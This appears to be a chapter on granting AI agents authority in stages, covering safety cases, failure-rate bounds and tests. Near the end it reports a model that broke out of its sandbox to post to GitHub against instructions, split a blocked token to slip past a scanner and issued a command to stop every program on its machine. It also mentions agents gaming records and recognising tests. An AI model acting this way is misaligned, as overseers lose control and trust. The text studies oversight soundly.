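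An agent should therefore leave irreversible steps until everything that might fail has succeeded. If the reservation, the deposit and the lunch order each have a 5% chance of failing, and the agent emails everyone before attempting them, it will have sent out a false invitation in

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

of cases. If it sends the emails last, none of these failures can make the invitation false.

Sometimes it is better to finish a job than to undo it. Garcia-Molina and Salem also describe recovery that continues forward from a saved point. If the email program crashes after sending 150 of the 200 invitations, the agent should send the other 50 instead of apologising to 150 people. It needs a reliable record of who has already received one, or it will invite some people twice. Refunds need similar protection, because a program that repeats a request after a lost reply may issue the refund twice.

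The agent may also be unable to compensate for its own actions. If its owner revokes its credentials halfway through the job, it can no longer cancel the room, so another program or a person needs a list of the completed steps and permission to reverse them.

Suppose an agent has leaked its access key by copying it into public error reports. The staff should first revoke the key to stop further misuse. Before they issue a new one, they should fix the error reports so they no longer include the key, and look for any accounts an intruder has created. Otherwise, the agent may publish the new key too, and an intruder with a separate account will still have access.

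## Evidence needed before a system is given more authority

After staff replace a leaked key, they have to decide whether to give the agent all its old permissions back. An owner faces a similar decision when an agent has worked well for months and could save more time if it needed fewer approvals. In both cases, someone has to predict how the system will behave with more authority, using evidence from when it had less.

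### Promotion and demotion

Under staged authority, a system first gives advice, then acts with approval, then acts under supervision, with a person on the loop. It must pass a test before each step up, and it moves back down after a violation. In *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents*, Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026) describe four stages of this kind and compare them with the gradual automation of driving. They would let an agent advance only on evidence of safety, predictability and alignment with human intent.

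The table applies the idea to the throughput agent in the polymer plant, with invented numbers.

| Stage | What the agent does | Test for the next stage | What sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | Proposes cuts, which operators make by hand | Engineers find nothing unsafe in 300 proposals | An unsafe proposal restarts the test |
| Act with approval | Makes a cut once an operator agrees | 300 approved cuts do no harm, and operators show they can cancel a bad one in time | An attempt to act without approval |
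| Act under supervision | Makes a cut unless an operator cancels it | None, because the owner plans no further stage | An attempt to exceed its limits, or a cut that an operator cancels as unsafe |

Demotion should be automatic because a manager who relies on the agent's output has a reason to delay it. The program that holds the credentials can switch the agent to a lower stage within seconds, and people can take longer to decide whether to promote it again. But if the same agent runs 40 plants and a violation at one demotes it at all of them, 40 control rooms start receiving approval requests at once. The owner has to check in advance that operators can handle the requests, or have the plants keep their current set-points until they can.

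AI companies may not have clearly assigned anyone the job of reducing an AI agent's deployment. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, used companies' published safety frameworks and other public material to reconstruct how a typical developer governs its internal agents. They found a named role with authority to expand an agent's deployment but none with authority to reduce it. A company may have someone with that authority without disclosing it.

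*Safe-SDL* (2026) gives the clearest numerical rule for promotion, in a proposal for self-driving laboratories, where AI plans experiments and robots carry them out. It defines six levels of autonomy, from manual control at level 0 to full autonomy at level 5, which it describes as out of reach at present. At level 2 a person continuously watches the system work, and at level 3 the system works within strict limits while a person stands by. A system needs an incident-free history of "typically hundreds of successful operations" to move from level 2 to level 3. An incident or a breach of its limits automatically lowers its level, and it can advance again only after staff have found the cause and verified a fix.

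### What hundreds of successes prove

The rule in *Safe-SDL* doesn't specify a failure rate, but one follows from the number of operations. If each operation fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n operations without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

A system with a higher failure rate than this would produce a record this clean less than one time in 20. The table applies the formula to a laboratory that runs 50 operations a day.

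| Operations without a failure | Time needed | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 days | 3% | Three every two days |
| 300 | 6 days | 1% | One every two days |
| 3,000 | 60 days | 1 in 1,000 | One every 20 days |
| 30,000 | 600 days | 1 in 10,000 | One every 200 days |

Hundreds of successes are enough to justify giving a system more authority if a failure means a spilled sample that a technician can wipe up, but far too few if a failure means a release of toxic gas, because a system with that record could still cause several releases a month.

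Some unsafe systems will also pass by luck. A system that fails once in 200 operations has a 22% chance of completing 300 without a failure. If the laboratory restarts the count after every failure, even a system that fails 1% of the time will eventually pass, after about 1,900 operations on average. *Safe-SDL* partly guards against this by requiring a verified fix before the system can advance. If nobody can show that a fix has worked, the failure should stay in the count. With one failure on record, the bound is about 4.7/n, so the laboratory would need about 475 operations to support a claim that the failure rate is at most 1%.

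Operating records alone are an impractical way to verify the most demanding reliability targets. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed an architect of driver-assistance systems whose target is one failure in 100 million hours. To support that figure from driving records alone, a company would need 300 million hours without a failure, which would take a fleet of 3,000 cars more than 11 years of driving day and night. The architect also said that assurance methods lag two to four steps behind what companies are already deploying.

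### Why a clean record may not carry over

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and that future operations will resemble them. If the laboratory runs its 300 operations in ten batches of 30, and success depends almost entirely on the chemicals in each batch, it has closer to ten independent trials than 300. With ten trials, the upper bound is 26% instead of 1%.

Rare faults may be missing from the record. If a pipette gets blocked on average once in 1,000 operations, there is a 74% chance that no blockage will occur in 300 operations. The laboratory would then not know how the system handles a blockage, which might be when it does something dangerous.

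A change to the model, its instructions or its tools creates a new system, and nobody can tell from the old record how much of it still applies. An underwater-vehicle consultant interviewed by Bosch and colleagues recalled engineers who extended a vehicle's autonomy without first repeating its controlled tests. In a later test, the $5 million vehicle went off course after the third obstacle and triggered its own kill switch, which worked.

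In *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, a survey of AI that helps keep online services running, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out that the interface an agent works through can change while the model's name stays the same. They would revoke an agent's promotion to higher authority after any material change to the evidence, the interface or the conditions of use. The agent would then return to shadow mode, in which it watches live incidents but cannot change anything, until new trials support promoting it again.

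Moving a system to a new site raises the same problem, even if the software is identical. A robot that has learned where one laboratory keeps its solvents may meet different bottles, sensors and room temperatures in another. Its record is still some evidence, particularly for tasks that depend little on the surroundings, but the new laboratory should start it at a lower stage of authority and run some trials of its own.

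Promotion also changes the conditions under which the system operates. A level 2 record describes the system and its human supervisor together. If the laboratory had no accidents because the supervisor stopped 12 of the 300 operations before they could do harm, the system alone might have caused 12. Before removing the supervisor, the laboratory needs to count each intervention as a system failure unless it can show that the intervention was unnecessary.

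### Testing what normal operation leaves out

Engineers can learn about rare faults much faster by causing them deliberately. The chance of harm from a fault is the chance that the fault occurs multiplied by the chance that the system mishandles it. If technicians block a pipette 300 times and the system copes every time, the chance of mishandling is at most about 1%. With one blockage per 1,000 operations, harm from blockages should occur in at most one operation in 100,000. The laboratory would have to run 300,000 ordinary operations without harm from a blockage to establish the same limit.

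This shortcut requires a good estimate of how often the fault occurs, and planted faults that resemble real ones. Zhao and colleagues warn that planted faults often differ from real ones. Real incidents may develop gradually, overlap or start with an outside supplier, whereas a test usually introduces one clear-cut fault. An agent may also learn to recognise a test by its conventions. Like simulators, these tests leave out any fault that nobody has thought of.

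Engineers should test the fallback separately, starting from the worst conditions in which it might have to take over. In the polymer plant, they could freeze the agent halfway through a cut or disconnect its network while throughput is near the minimum. They should then measure whether the reactor reaches a safe temperature and stays there.

A restart test interrupts the agent partway through a job and then restarts it. The agent shouldn't repeat a payment, treat an outdated approval as current or regain a permission that somebody revoked while it was off.

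Both the software and its operators need testing. To test diagnosis, trainers can plant a fault, show operators the agent's explanation, which is wrong in some trials, and ask them what is happening and what they would do. Showing with 95% confidence that operators fail at most one time in ten takes 29 successes in a row, ideally from many different people, because 29 trials with one expert mainly measure that expert. A plant with 20 successes and no failures could only claim a failure rate below about 14%.

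An overload test should reproduce the worst foreseeable hour at the plant. Trainers can add requests and alarms until operators begin to miss deadlines, which shows how many agents one person can supervise at peak load. Waymo would have learned little about the San Francisco blackout from a trial at the average rate of requests.

### A safety case for a supervised agent

No single test shows that the whole arrangement is safe, so an argument is needed to connect these results. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers took an interest in them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them as one way for developers of the most advanced models to explain why a system is safe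 enough.

A safety case states an objective, the arguments that the system meets it, the evidence for each argument and the conditions the case depends on. For the throughput agent at the third stage, the objective might be that its cuts almost never overheat the reactor. The case would apply to one version of the agent, in one plant, with a stated number of operators on duty. Its outline could look like this.

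| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot exceed its limits | The program that holds the credentials refused every forbidden request in testing | Another route to the set-points |
| Harmful cuts within the limits are rare | 300 cuts without one | A new model or a new grade of polymer |
| An operator cancels a harmful cut in time | 29 successes in 29 timed trials during alarm floods | Fewer staff, or a bad sensor that misleads both the agent and the operator |
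| The trip shuts the reactor down if the operator fails | Regular tests of the trip, which has its own sensor | An overdue test or a shared power supply |
| Staff can restart the plant safely | Rehearsals with a check before each step | Staff who have not practised recently |

The right-hand column makes the case useful after approval. If the plant cuts its night shift from three operators to two, the owner can see that the third claim needs new evidence and can return the agent to acting with approval until the trials are complete.

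The claims also allow a rough calculation. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 cuts a year. At most 1% are harmful, the operator misses at most one harmful cut in ten, and the trip fails one time in 100. If these failures are independent, the reactor overheats at most about

1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.01 times a year,

or once in 100 years. That is too often if overheating could cause an explosion. At 1,000 cuts a year, the owner would need three years of clean records to improve the figure to once in 1,000 years. Setting a higher minimum flow might achieve as much in an afternoon, because it would remove many of the harmful cuts the agent could make. The calculation depends on the independence of the failures, which is why the sensor shared by the agent and the operator deserves as much attention as any of the numbers.

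### What organisations do at present

Few published systems have evidence of this kind. Zhao and colleagues audited 22 systems that use language models to handle faults in online services, and classified each by the most authority it had exercised in an evaluation. Fourteen only gave advice. Six chose their own queries to investigate a fault but changed nothing. None had been evaluated at the next stage, in which a person approves each action. Two acted within preset limits without approval for each action.

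One of those two, Nissist, carries out the troubleshooting-guide steps that its software supports and leaves the rest to engineers. Its evidence is a user study with 20 engineers and five incidents. The other, STRATUS, can undo its changes, but its developers evaluated it only in test environments. No controlled comparison in live use has shown that services recovered better with either system, or what side effects either had.

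Zhao and colleagues found one system in the wider literature with evidence that strong. Narya, which predates language-model agents, predicts failures in cloud computers and takes one of a small set of preventive actions. Its developers measured the results in live use over 15 months. Such a comparison is feasible because Narya has so few actions to choose from, which is a good reason to begin with narrow authority. The survey covers published evaluations, so companies may have stronger unpublished evidence.

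Benchmark scores are weak evidence for giving a system more authority. In a set of 500 simulated incidents that Zhao and colleagues describe, agents named the right service in 76% of cases but found the complete set of causes in only 20.7%. An agent that restarts the right service for the wrong reason may restore it temporarily but leave the fault in place. Zhao and colleagues therefore hold that no claim should go beyond the most realistic setting in which it has been tested. For example, success on old records doesn't justify permission to change a live service.

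#### Practitioners' expectations

Bosch and colleagues held 18 interviews in March and April 2026 with practitioners in fields including telecoms, defence, banking and aviation. Nearly all the practitioners treated a human in the loop as today's default, and many expected to move people onto the loop as confidence grew. One consultant on underwater vehicles wanted people in the loop at the start and would gradually release them from that role. Individual users of coding agents already make this move without a formal test when they turn on automatic approval.

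A defence architect said that national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions, so a better safety record wouldn't by itself permit more autonomy. The researchers chose participants for variety, and many talked about AI that writes software rather than AI that runs equipment. The interviews are therefore a guide to how engineers think about giving systems more authority, but not to how many firms are about to do so.

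#### Certificates from an outside body

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes that a third party, such as a government institute or a non-profit, should issue autonomy certificates. The developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", an argument that the agent behaves at a stated level of autonomy and no higher. The certifier would run private tests before issuing a certificate. A change to the model, its tools or its surroundings could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would then have to renew it. Minor updates would go through a faster procedure.

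Feng and colleagues suggest using an assisted evaluation to find an agent's level of autonomy. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it doesn't reach a required score, a user gives approvals, then advice, then more active help, until it does. This measures how much help the agent needs to succeed, which is different from how much supervision it needs to be safe. With a required score of 90%, an agent could qualify as fully autonomous while failing one task in ten, and some of those failures could be disastrous. A certificate would therefore be one piece of evidence in a safety case, as Feng and colleagues suggest, but couldn't replace the safety case.

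#### OpenAI's suspended model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that lost its access and later regained some of it. The company had built the model to work alone for very long periods and was using it internally. In one task, the model was told to post results only to Slack, but the project's own guidelines were to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to block outside access, and posted the results on GitHub. In another task, a scanner blocked an access token, so the model split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled it later.

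OpenAI's tests before deployment had not captured this behaviour. Earlier models usually stopped when blocked, so the company had little reason to test for persistence. OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It trained the model to retain instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. The company then replayed a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved, and restored limited internal access.

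OpenAI reported that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, that those they missed were of low severity, and that there was no serious circumvention in the several weeks after access resumed. These are the developer's claims about its own product. It published neither the number of replays nor the share of unwanted actions caught, so outsiders can't calculate an upper bound on how often the safeguards miss one. OpenAI acknowledges that a replayed model doesn't always try the same thing again. A clean replay may therefore mean that the safeguards worked or that the model never misbehaved, so only replays in which the model attempts an unwanted action should count.

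The severity ratings also need an independent check. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command to stop every program it had permission to stop on the machine it was using, but the command timed out before it ran. An assessor who considered what the command could have done might rate the case as more severe than one who considered only what happened. Still, OpenAI's sequence of limited access, suspension, new tests and partial restoration is close to what *Safe-SDL* recommends, except that people decided when to suspend the model.

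#### Authority during training

A model can also do harm during training if it has tools that reach other systems. After its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI wrote that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with their capabilities. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes OpenAI's work to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training. Independent tests are needed to establish whether the containment holds, because this is only a description of what OpenAI is working on.

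*Safety cases for frontier AI* says developers should justify developing a system, which includes training it, as well as deploying it. A safety case for training is harder to write than one for deployment because the model changes throughout the run, so a test of last week's version may be weak evidence about next week's. The developer would have to rely mainly on limits that hold however the model behaves, such as a network with no route to the internet. It would also have to test those limits against a persistent attacker, since OpenAI's long-running model escaped a sandbox that earlier models had left alone.

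### Whether staged authority rewards a quiet record

A system may have a clean record because it is safe, because nothing difficult has happened yet, or because problems went unreported. A process that grants authority in stages can treat all three cases the same. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case was undermined by a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because the type had flown successfully for some 30 years.

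Automatic demotion may make the problem worse. If a plant loses its agent for a month after every reported incident, operators have a reason to describe the next one as a minor adjustment. An agent can also keep its record clean by avoiding hard cases. Zhao and colleagues point out that a system can appear more accurate if it attempts only easy incidents or passes unresolved ones to its operators.

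The decision to give a system more authority should depend on what the system has faced rather than how long it has gone without trouble. A month in which an agent handled 300 planted faults is better evidence of its safety than a year in which nothing went wrong. Zhao and colleagues propose publishing the number of cases an agent was eligible to handle beside the number it attempted. They would also count a well-judged request for help as a correct result, so that an agent doesn't have to guess to earn more authority.

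To reduce under-reporting, the program that holds the credentials can log refused requests and cancelled actions automatically, so those records don't depend on anyone's willingness to report. For near misses that only people notice, a plant could follow aviation's example. American pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a NASA-run scheme can usually avoid a penalty. A plant could likewise investigate a voluntary report before deciding whether to demote the agent, while keeping demotion automatic for violations in the log.

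If a system behaves differently when it recognises a test, more trials would only make its record look better. A plant can make tests harder to recognise by mixing them into ordinary work, but it can't be sure that this has worked. The reactor trip and the limits on the system's credentials should stay in place at every stage, however good the record, because they protect the reactor even if the record is misleading.
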